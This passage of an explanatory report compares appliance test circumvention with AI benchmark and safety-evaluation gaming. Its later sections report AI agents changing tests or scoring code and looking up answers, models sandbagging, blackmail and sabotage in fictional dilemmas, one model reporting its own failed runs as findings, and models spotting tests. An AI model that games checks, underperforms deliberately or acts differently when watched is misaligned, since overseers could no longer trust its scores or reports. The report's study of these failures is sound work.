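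The committee also re-estimated how much efficiency had improved since 1998, using one manufacturer's records for refrigerators of about 450 litres. Their consumption fell by 21% between 1998 and 2004 under the new method, while the official average fell by 55% under the old one. If these refrigerators were typical, about three-fifths of the official improvement was test-only gain. That is close to the 65% that Reynaert and Sallee found for cars, but the Japanese estimate is much weaker because it covers only one manufacturer and one size, and because the committee had to infer the effect of door openings in earlier years from 2005 models.

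Manufacturers had worked for years to reduce consumption at 25 °C with few door openings, and some of those savings did not carry over to kitchens. This estimate doesn't show that they cheated, but the committee still saw the behaviour as a problem and urged them to develop energy-saving technology for actual use instead of for the measuring method.

The new test brought the label closer to energy use in homes, coming within 12% of actual use for the four models in Saito's comparison. Manufacturers could still circumvent it, because the test conditions remain fixed and public. A controller could be programmed to recognise 35 regular door openings, though that would be harder than recognising a door that never opens.

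### New television footage

The ten-minute television clip from 2007 stayed in the American test until 2023, when the Department of Energy adopted a newer industry standard. The new standard's footage includes high-dynamic-range video, and it requires testing in more than one picture setting. The Natural Resources Defense Council had exposed the old test's weaknesses in both areas in 2016.

Since March 2021, EU television labels have shown a separate energy class for high dynamic range, so buyers can see when a set uses far more power in that format. Neither change prevents a manufacturer from tuning its dimming feature to the new footage, which is as fixed and public as the old clip was.

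### The vacuum cleaner label that a court struck down

Regulators can also lose a label by requiring realistic tests before a repeatable method exists. From September 2014, all vacuum cleaners sold in the EU needed an energy label, and laboratories tested them with an empty dust container. The British manufacturer Dyson objected that the test favoured its competitors. Vacuum cleaners with bags lose performance as the bag fills, but Dyson argued that its bagless "cyclonic" models do not.

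Dyson lost its first case in 2015 but won on appeal, and the case returned to the General Court, the EU's second-highest court. In November 2018 that court annulled the whole labelling regulation. Its press release, *The General Court annuls the regulation on the energy labelling* (2018), explains that EU law required a test "as close as possible to actual conditions of use", with some dust in the container. The European Commission had chosen a test with an empty container, so the court did not need to decide whether a good test with dust existed.

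The European standard did contain a test with dust, but it had no single definition of a loaded container. *Dyson and Others v Commission* (2021), a later judgment of the General Court, describes how the laboratory fed dust into the machine until

- an indicator signalled that the container was full;
- the pressure measured inside the machine had dropped by 40%; or
- the machine had received 100 grams of dust per litre of container volume.

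One model might stop at the first condition with little dust inside, and another at the third with much more. The test could show how much one vacuum cleaner's performance deteriorated as it filled with dust, but it was a poor basis for comparing two models. The experts who wrote the standard also worried that future machines might detect the dust test and change their electricity use.

The Commission had known about the problem. In its 2013 regulation, it kept testing with an empty container but promised to review within five years whether testing with a partly filled one was feasible. In 2015 it asked CENELEC to develop a repeatable method. A February 2019 report then compared results from laboratories that had tested vacuum cleaners with empty, half-filled and heavily loaded containers. The laboratories' results agreed less as the amount of dust increased.

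By then the label was gone, since the annulment had taken effect on 19 January 2019. That June, a review for the Commission concluded that the technical uncertainties were still too great for a partly loaded test. According to the review, an energy label would be the best option for consumers if someone could develop a suitable test. The review also cast some doubt on the size of the original error, because a dusty machine picks up less dirt but also uses less electricity, which partly offsets the lost performance.

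Dyson asked for €176.1 million in damages for lost business. The General Court rejected the claim in December 2021, explaining in *Energy consumption of cyclonic bagless vacuum cleaners* (2021) that the Commission had legitimate doubts about the accuracy of the dust test and had acted as a careful authority could have. Dyson appealed, and the EU's highest court dismissed the claim for good in January 2024. The court's press release, *Energy labelling of vacuum cleaners* (2024), cites the technical complexity of the problem as one reason the Commission's error was excusable.

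The two outcomes were legally consistent but served buyers poorly. The empty-container test may have misled people choosing between a bagged and a bagless model, but it could still have helped them compare two bagged models that lost performance at a similar rate. The court could strike down the test but not write a better one, so after the annulment buyers had no official energy label for either comparison.

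A regulator could avoid some of this conflict by keeping a simple laboratory test and measuring ordinary use separately. Article 37 of the 2024 ecodesign law lets the Commission require appliances to record their own energy use and require manufacturers to report the data at least once a year. Owners of connected appliances would have to consent, so the sample might not represent all households. But if one refrigerator model used 40% more energy than the figure on its label in thousands of homes, and similar models used 10% more, authorities would know which one to investigate.

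### Independent checks on Energy Star

Some weaknesses lie outside the test procedure. In 2010 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits American federal programmes for Congress, set up four fictitious companies and submitted 20 invented products to the voluntary Energy Star programme for certification. The programme approved 15 of them, including an alarm clock that ran on petrol, rejected two and made no decision on the other three.

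Until 2011, Energy Star relied heavily on manufacturers' own claims. It then began requiring test results from a recognised laboratory and approval by an independent certification body. The certification bodies also had to retest some certified models each year. These rules make it much harder to certify bogus products, such as a petrol-powered alarm clock. Retesting units taken from shops can also reveal whether a manufacturer submitted a specially prepared or selected unit for the original test.

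They do little about circumvention, since controls that respond to a test work just as well in an independent laboratory.

The Department of Energy tightened its own rules at about the same time. Its *Energy conservation program certification compliance and enforcement for consumer products* (2011) required manufacturers to certify every year that their products met the minimum standards. They normally had to test at least two units of each model, but for some products they could use a computer simulation instead. The department expected the new procedures to take a typical company about 20 hours, not counting the tests.

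These were still mainly the manufacturers' own tests. The department had considered verification testing by independent laboratories but postponed it to a later rule. It did give manufacturers in a few product groups more reason to be careful. Makers of external power supplies, for instance, could certify a whole family of designs at once, but if one model failed, the entire family counted as non-compliant.

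The department can also demand units from a manufacturer and send someone to observe the testing, but the manufacturer may supply golden samples.

### Brazil's formula check

Brazil solved a narrower problem without new laboratory work. Some air conditioners had earned better efficiency ratings by consuming more electricity in one of three tests. Silva and colleagues describe several possible responses. Inmetro could have dropped the optional third test, but that would have removed the reward for models that save energy in mild weather. A fourth test at minimum output would have improved the calculation, but laboratories had trouble measuring such low output reliably.

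Inmetro instead added a consistency condition. The formula estimates efficiency at 29 °C and 60% of full load, while the laboratory measures it at the same temperature and 50% load. An air conditioner that can vary its speed should be more efficient at the lighter load, so Inmetro requires the measured figure to be higher than the estimate. Product 1, the honest model, passed with a measured efficiency of 6.39 and an estimate of 6.23. Product 2 failed, with a measured efficiency of 5.67 and an estimate of 6.46.

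Manufacturers said the condition was too technical and proposed a simpler one. A model would pass if its rating from all three tests was no more than 40% above its rating from the two compulsory tests. Product 1 gained 15% from the third test and product 2 gained 118%, so product 1 would again pass and product 2 would again fail. But the simpler condition would miss smaller manipulations and, used alone, would penalise a model that really did save a great deal in mild weather. Inmetro decided to accept a model that met either condition.

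A rough calculation shows how much room this compromise leaves. Suppose that product 2 would honestly have drawn 408 W in the half-load test at 35 °C, as estimated earlier, and that its other two readings stay the same. Putting higher readings into the rating formula gives these limits:

| Check | Highest reading that passes | Resulting rating |
|---|---|---|
| Honest test, for comparison | 408 W | 5.5 |
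| Inmetro's condition | about 437 W | 5.8 |
| Industry's 40% limit | about 457 W | 6.0 |
| No check (the declared reading) | 587 W | 7.6 |

The compromise therefore removes about three-quarters of product 2's unearned gain. The remaining half a point could still matter at a class boundary. Under the 2023 limit of 5.5, it would move the model from the edge of class A to comfortably inside it, but the model would still be well short of the 2026 limit of 7.0.

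Inmetro learned of the problem only because it had published every test result, which let two companies spot the mismatch. If the institute had published only ratings, product 2 would have looked like an excellent air conditioner. Silva and colleagues knew of no other country that published as much detail, and suggested that this might be why nobody had noticed the trick elsewhere. They also reported the flaw to ISO, the organisation behind the formula.

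Early publication limited the number of products the correction affected. Inmetro acted when only 43 models had the new rating. It expected about 300 to have it by the end of 2022, so a year's delay could have affected many more.

Publication works best when a trick leaves an inconsistency in the data and a competitor has a reason to look for it. The readings from a refrigerator that detects when it is being tested don't describe how it performs in a kitchen, but they may still be consistent with each other.

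### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The EU has been strengthening its powers, at least in law. The 2024 ecodesign law requires each country to plan market surveillance "on an adequate scale", including laboratory checks where appropriate. If a product fails, the authority can recover the cost of testing from the company. Countries must be able to fine offenders and temporarily exclude them from public contracts.

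These provisions are meant to help authorities with small budgets, which can check few models because laboratory tests are expensive. It is not yet clear whether they will lead to more testing. By July 2028, the Commission must publish its first report on checks, violations and penalties under the new law. The report will also compare what authorities did with what they had planned.

The United States has kept its ban on circumvention while trying to limit future efficiency standards. The ban, in section 429.102, was still in the federal regulations in February 2026, according to the copy on CustomsMobile. In July, the Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026) announced a proposal to change how the government sets standards. *DOE proposes updates to process rule for energy efficiency standards* (Tamborrino, 2026) reported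 that the proposal would revive a rule from the first Trump administration that the Biden administration had reversed.

The department argued that past standards had raised prices and restricted choice. A consumer advocate told Walton (2026, *DOE wants to 'permanently end' appliance efficiency requirements*) that the proposal would create an "obstacle course of restrictions" for the efficiency programme. Walton reported in August (2026, *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes*) that manufacturers welcomed a more predictable process but did not want the changes to apply to existing standards. They may have already invested in meeting those standards, and a retroactive change would help competitors that had not.

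The proposal could either reduce gaming or encourage it. Beveridge & Diamond had warned, apparently in 2021, that ever-tighter efficiency requirements put pressure on manufacturers and made circumvention more likely. Slower tightening would ease that pressure, but it could also keep old test procedures in use for longer, giving manufacturers more time to fit products to them.

Two other American programmes changed in the same months. In August, a federal court ordered the Department of Energy to reconsider its 2024 efficiency rule for ovens, stoves and cooktops (Farah, 2026, *Court nixes Biden-era efficiency rule for cooking appliances*). In September, the department and the Environmental Protection Agency completed a transition plan for Energy Star. An efficiency specialist quoted in *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan* (Freedman, 2026) thought the department's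 record with a similar partnership, the Better Buildings Initiative, showed it could make Energy Star work.

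## Do developers fit AI models to capability benchmarks?

Some developers do fit their models to benchmarks. In April 2025, Meta entered one version of Llama 4 in a popular public ranking and released a different one to users. Few other cases are as clear, because a benchmark score can rise without a matching improvement in actual use even when nobody cheats. A developer may train on data that happens to contain the test, publish the best score from many variants, or test a model with more generous settings than customers get. The model may also find a way to get credit for work it has not done.

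### The best of 27 variants

Chatbot Arena, the ranking that Meta entered, scores models by visitors' votes rather than against an answer key. Visitors type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical formula turns the votes into a score for each model. A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes against the other model.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million of these contests. They found that the Arena's operator, LMArena, let some developers test several unreleased variants in private and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 10 private variants tested by Google and 27 by Meta between January and March 2025, when Meta was about to release Llama 4. Meta had another 16 in the Arena's separate ranking for image tasks.

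Choosing the highest score inflates it even if all the variants are equally good. Each score depends on a limited number of votes, so it contains some random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, then on average

best score of 27 = true score + 2.0 × standard deviation of one score

Singh and colleagues submitted some models of their own, and most of the scores had 95% intervals of about ±20 points. This implies a standard deviation of about 10, so the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high. They also submitted one model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. A 17-point gap is ordinary for scores with this much error, so luck alone can move a model several places.

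Real variants also differ in quality, and the paper is inconsistent about how much a developer gains by choosing among them. It gives the simulated gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. The smaller figure implies that the variants' scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with the 10 that voting error alone would cause. In that case, about 43 of the 50 points would reflect voters' real preference for the chosen variant, and about 7 would disappear in a fresh vote. But a fresh vote on the Arena can't show whether the chosen variant is also better at other work.

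A manufacturer that submits the most economical of ten refrigerators for testing still sells its customers average ones. A developer can give every user an exact copy of the winning variant, in which case only luck inflates the score. With Llama 4, however, Meta entered an experimental variant optimised for conversation and released a different model for download, so the variant it entered was a true golden sample.

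LMArena changed its policies and said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Meta said that it experiments with many custom variants, and denied having trained its models on test sets. LMArena also defended private testing in general, arguing that it is not unfair if some developers choose to submit more models than others. Singh and colleagues believe that only some developers knew they could do this, and they found no private variants from academic laboratories.

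Most of the paper's authors had an interest in the result because they worked for Cohere, a competing developer that had already asked LMArena why one of its models appeared so rarely. But LMArena did not deny the practice and defended it, so the main dispute is over whether it is fair and how large its effect is.

### Training on prompts from the Arena

Private testing also supplies training data, because a developer that runs its own model for the Arena can record every prompt visitors send to the model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received a combined 29.7%.

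To measure the value of Arena data, researchers trained versions of one model with the same training budget but different shares of that data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test drawn from Arena prompts. The extra data had limited benefits for other tasks.

This pattern suggests that most of the gain was specific to Arena-style prompts. The gain may still be useful, since people ask chatbots similar questions outside the Arena. Owners of the washing machine tuned to the official loads may also have benefited when their laundry resembled the test. The experiment shows that a developer could gain a lot from training on Arena data, but not that Google or OpenAI did so.

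### Answers in the training data

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI checked for it by writing GSM1k, a new set of school arithmetic problems designed to match a popular public set. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the strongest models did about equally well on both.

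The most important recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bugs from 12 open-source software projects. The model gets a description of each bug and the code from before programmers fixed it. It writes a repair, which a program checks with tests the model hasn't seen. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, for two reasons.

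One was that many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

| Finding | Share of audited problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require one particular way of writing the repair | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
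| No serious flaw | 40.6% | 56 |

In one problem, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", but that name does not appear in the description. A model that fixes the bug correctly but uses another name fails.

The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full benchmark. If no model could solve any of them without inside knowledge of the benchmark, the highest possible score without that knowledge would be 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

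The other reason was contamination. Faulty tests lower a model's score, but a model trained on the original repair can pass them anyway by reproducing the name they require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score rose over the previous six months. Some of these successes may have been good guesses, and memory may also have helped GPT-5.2 with easier tasks, so its test-only gain could be smaller or larger than 6.2 points.

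Even a suspicious success can reflect useful knowledge. One task on the Django software required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django added the setting around version 4.1. An experienced Django programmer might know that too, and it would help in ordinary work. Remembering the exact lines of an old fix is much less useful, because that bug has already been fixed.

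OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the old code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced a task description and its repair from the task's ID alone. These results show that the models' training data included some of the answers, but OpenAI did not report how many tasks this affected or how many points it added to each score.

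Contamination of this kind is more likely to be accidental than deliberate. The projects are public, and developers train on large amounts of public code, so a model can learn the repairs without anyone intending to target the benchmark. Models from three competing companies have the same problem, which also suggests a common source. But developers know which benchmarks they will report, and they can remove known test material from their training data. Some test authors add a *canary string*, a distinctive piece of text that makes their files easy to filter out. If a developer doesn't use it, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the developer was careless or acted deliberately.

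Appliances have no close counterpart to accidental contamination, because manufacturers don't build refrigerators out of material that may contain the test.

OpenAI now recommends another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It found some contamination there too, but the cases were rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research group Epoch AI also rates that benchmark "Flawed". Flawed benchmarks may be common. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* for 23 October that the group had just reviewed eight other benchmarks. It judged one sound and three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

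### Favourable settings

A developer can also raise a score by changing the scaffold, the software around the model. In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that test how well a player explores an unfamiliar environment. MindStudio, which sells software for building AI agents, notes that GPT-6 Astra was tested with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. OpenAI's chart compared this result with results from older models tested under less favourable conditions.

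The comparison therefore mixes the effects of a better model and a better scaffold. Running an older model with the same adapter would help separate them.

The adapter isn't unfair in itself. If OpenAI's products also preserve the model's reasoning between steps, a test that discards that reasoning would understate what customers get. The adapter would be misleading if only the test version had it, as with the dishwasher whose manufacturer told laboratories, but not buyers, to remove a rack. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, considered the result a real advance. In a statement that OpenAI published, Kamradt reported that the model beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of the levels.

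Extra time and computing power can also inflate a model's score, so it helps when developers report how much of each a model used. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task and 65.7% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol at about 75 minutes. The newer model took about half as long, so a longer time limit cannot explain its higher score.

### Agents that fool the scoring program

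An AI *agent* is a model that can use tools, for example to run code or search the web. These tools give it ways to pass a test without doing the task. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, discussed the problem in late 2025 in a research post by Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. A background page published by NIST collects examples that other evaluators had found:

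- METR, an independent evaluation group, saw models change the tests or scoring code, or find the answer used to check their work.
- Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Performance fell by about 15% when it blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks.
- Users of SWE-bench Verified found agents searching a project's saved history for later versions of the code, which could reveal the repair.
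- Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that no model could solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally did so more often.

The Scale AI result comes closest to a modified test, but the 15% drop may overstate the effect of cheating, because blocking the site also removed access to legitimate information.

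CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or understood that it was doing something wrong. The international refrigerator standard similarly defines a circumvention device by its effect on the measurement. This approach makes sense for interpreting scores, because a model that copies an answer hasn't shown that it can repair software, even if its instructions allowed copying.

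The developer may not have intended the cheating either. Developers train many agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program rewards successful attempts. If the program also rewards a loophole, the model can learn to look for loopholes elsewhere. Household appliances don't do this. A refrigerator can respond to a closed door, but it can't find the laboratory's meter and change the reading. Even if the developer didn't intend the cheating, it benefits from the higher score, and competitors whose models follow the evaluator's intent look worse.

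An agent can pass some benchmarks without attempting the work. *How AI Agents Cheat Benchmarks*, a summary of an audit by UC Berkeley researchers, reports that they got near-perfect scores on eight prominent agent benchmarks without solving a single task. The researchers were looking for loopholes, so this doesn't mean that the published scores of ordinary models were false, but a high score on those benchmarks isn't sufficient evidence of capability without a record of how the agent got it. CAISI has built a tool to search its own past records for cheating, according to NIST.

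### Equal on the index, unequal at work

The best check on an appliance's energy label is to meter the appliance in a home. The nearest equivalent for AI is to give models real work and have people judge the results. Epoch AI did this with tasks from its own research and publishing. It also combines scores from many benchmarks into a single figure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so benchmark performance can be compared with performance on the real tasks.

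Hong tested six models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Each model's score was the share of items on a grading list that its work satisfied. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tied on the index. Hong, Burnham and Bye summarised an earlier round, which Epoch ran in October, in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026).

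| Model | Round | Epoch's index | Epoch's work tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | roughly level with Fable 5.2 | 65% |

If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's models improved both on the index and at work, while OpenAI's improved only on the index. One explanation is that OpenAI's gain was specific to benchmarks, but there are at least two others.

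Chance is one possible explanation. The October round had only 11 tasks, and each model got one attempt at each. Its summary does not include the number of graders. If the difference between two models' scores varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would then be suggestive but far from conclusive.

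The other explanation is that the models are good at different things. Lee broke down an earlier version of the index in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Epoch's tasks include designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments, but no mathematics problems. Two models with the same overall index can therefore perform differently on these tasks even if neither developer tuned its model to a benchmark.

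The ranking also changes with the type of work tested. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance, law and biology, though they found it weak at software engineering. On 50 tax assignments in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 9.6% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%. Surge counted an attempt as a pass only if it satisfied 95% of the grading list.

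Hong and colleagues say that an employee who handed in any of the October results would have had to revise or redo them, so Epoch's 65% does not mean that a model could take over 65% of the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the failures as a finding about the models. A benchmark with fixed questions would be unlikely to reveal such a mistake, because the model being tested wouldn't have to design an experiment.

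Epoch's selection of tasks also lowers the average score. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that models have mastered can keep a test's average low while the models become more useful.

### Freelance projects and a lenient judge

A second study of paid work, the Remote Labor Index, covers freelance projects such as architectural plans, animated videos and data analysis. Human judges compare each AI result with a professional's, and count the project as automated only if the AI's version is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports an automation rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best agent's rate was 2.5% when the index first appeared,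 less than a year before.

Part of this rise may come from better test conditions. The center gave the newer models up to 24 hours per project and added a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted it or the money ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the other two had $50 because, the center explained, Fable 5 costs more to run and would otherwise have hit the limit too often. Testers would have to run an older model with the same critic and a comparable budget to find out how much of the improvement came from the model.

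The center also tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent. It adjusted this automated judge until its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human one, and then used it on two newer models:

| Models | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

GPT-5.5 gained about 15 points over the earlier models when scored by the automated judge, but about 3 when scored by people, so about four-fifths of the apparent gain appeared only in the automated scores. For Opus 4.8, the share was about two-thirds.

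No developer had tuned its model to this judge, but it still scored the newer models' work higher than people who opened the files did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver a realistic picture of it. The picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the three-dimensional model was crude. An automated judge that can't operate the design software properly will miss this. The judge did rank the models in nearly the same order as people did, so it could still be useful for deciding which model is better, though not by how much.

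These studies show that benchmark scores can greatly overstate how much paid work a model can do, but the gap doesn't measure gaming, because it could exist even if the developer were honest. Hong and colleagues give three reasons for the gap, and only one is training to the test. Benchmark authors also choose tasks that are easy to grade, and they often set the difficulty to distinguish new models from old ones instead of from skilled people.

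### Gains outside the benchmarks

Much of the rise in scores reflects real ability. Some of the best evidence comes from mathematics, because a model can't copy a proof that nobody has written. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics before its release. The model also scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems. That score alone might have raised suspicions of contamination, but the results on open problems make it much more believable.

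Software attacks are also hard to fake. An attacker can study a published security fix to learn what was wrong before all users have installed it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* for 11 November, describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model with downloadable weights, used such fixes to break into six recent versions of the Firefox browser. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed no human help. The model built webpages that could read files from a visitor's computer, so success required a working attack on real software rather than a match with an answer key. Epoch ran the experiment offline and could not get the same result with Chrome.

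Epoch also made a direct check for prior knowledge with the strategy game Slay the Spire. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. The game is nearly a decade old and the models know a lot about it, so the researchers also had them play its sequel, which came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart give these results for the hardest difficulty:

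| Game | GPT-6 Astra | Top human players |
|---|---|---|
| Slay the Spire | 17% | about 85% |
| Slay the Spire 2 | 35% | about 95% |

The sequel is easier at this level, so the model's higher win rate there doesn't show that it played better. But relative to the best human players, it did at least as well in the sequel as in the original, with a win rate about 37% of theirs, compared with 20% in the original. If the model had relied mainly on memorised advice about the original, we would expect it to do worse in the sequel relative to those players.

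In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by the independent evaluator METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in November that public models are quickly getting better at abilities relevant to AI research and that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

The evidence therefore doesn't support applying Reynaert and Sallee's 65% estimate for European cars to AI. AI benchmarks seldom stay in use as long as the car test did, and developers rarely publish real-world data comparable to the fuel-card records, such as how often customers accept a model's work. The 31 suspicious successes on SWE-bench Verified suggest that contamination could account for roughly 6 points of a score near 80%, but nobody has measured its total effect. On Chatbot Arena, choosing the highest scorer among 27 equally good variants would add about 20 points through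 luck, enough to change a close ranking but not to make a poor model look like a leading one.

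## Do safety evaluations of AI show the same pattern?

Safety scores can improve without a matching improvement in behaviour, as happened in experiments at Anthropic when researchers trained a model on situations much like those in the test. It is harder to say how much of the recent improvement in scores is of this kind, because some of the newest models often suspect they are being tested.

### When a low score is convenient

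Developers want high scores on tests of honesty or of refusing harmful requests, but a low score is more convenient on a test of dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks. A developer can get a low score without falsifying anything by giving the model poor tools, too little time or only one attempt.

Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of network in 20% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt per network reports 20%. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who can try ten times succeeds with a probability of

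1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

*Sandbagging* means deliberately underperforming on a test. Brazilian manufacturers did something similar when they made air conditioners run badly in one test to get a better rating. In AI, the developer or the model could be responsible. A low score alone doesn't show whether the model held back, lacked the ability or was poorly tested.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tries to draw out as much of their ability as it can. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions for its cyberattack tests as deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters turned off.

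A test can still understate risk by accident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes an AISI experiment that tested whether models would attack people unconnected to their task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 8% of runs. But 153 of its 200 runs ended early because the model reached the limit on how much text it could process. The researchers think longer runs might have produced more attacks, so the 8% figure may be too low.

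### Training on situations like the test

A developer can raise a model's score for good behaviour by training it on situations like those in the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the improvement carries over to other situations.

Anthropic's Claude 4 models, like those of other developers, were known to sometimes take seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model reads a company's emails, learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair, and could try blackmail. Two others give it the chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged across the three scenarios. It had finished its initial training before Anthropic published them, so it can't have memorised them.

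The researchers then gave copies of the model different kinds of extra training. The table shows the amount of training in *tokens*, the words and word fragments that models process.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour in the three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the model reasoning about its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
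| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the test eventually almost eliminated misbehaviour there, but did not reduce it on Anthropic's separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of situations. The model trained to give advice did best on that audit, although its training looked much less like the test. In its training examples, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, whereas in the test the model has to act.

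By the report's earlier formula, training on similar dilemmas improved the score by about 21 points on the standard test and by roughly nothing on the audit. Those 21 points aren't necessarily all a test-only gain. The audit also measures other kinds of behaviour, so the model may really have become less likely to blackmail anyone. The developer would create a false impression by presenting the score as evidence of good behaviour in general.

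Kutasov and colleagues considered this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Anthropic used it on only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also differed in other ways.

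The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. Claude wrote the advice and then revised it to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and behave. A model trained on the unrevised advice still misbehaved in 19% of runs, barely less than with no extra training. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

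In a version of the sabotage dilemma, Sonnet 4 also behaved much better when the scenario called it Claude than when the scenario gave it another name. A name should make no difference to whether sabotage is acceptable, so changing it works like modifying the test. The result suggests that Sonnet 4 had learned some of its good behaviour as part of a character called Claude and didn't fully apply it elsewhere.

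These are Anthropic's own results, mostly from its small and medium-sized models, and the audit covers only a limited set of faults. The company has used the May paper's broader training methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, but they have not solved the problem. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) said in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

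### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, could lead a model to behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, even if it was not trained on cases like those in the test. Researchers measure this ability in several ways, which can give very different results.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested whether AI models can tell evaluations from real use. They showed models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks from 61 datasets and asked how likely each was to come from a test. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

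This shows that a model can recognise tests when asked, but not that it considers whether it is being tested while it works. To find out, researchers search the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts, for signs of suspicion. They can also ask the model about the task's purpose after it has finished. Järviniemi and colleagues used both methods on Claude Mythos 5. It raised the possibility of a behaviour test in its chain of thought in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards, it identified the task as one in 45% of runs.

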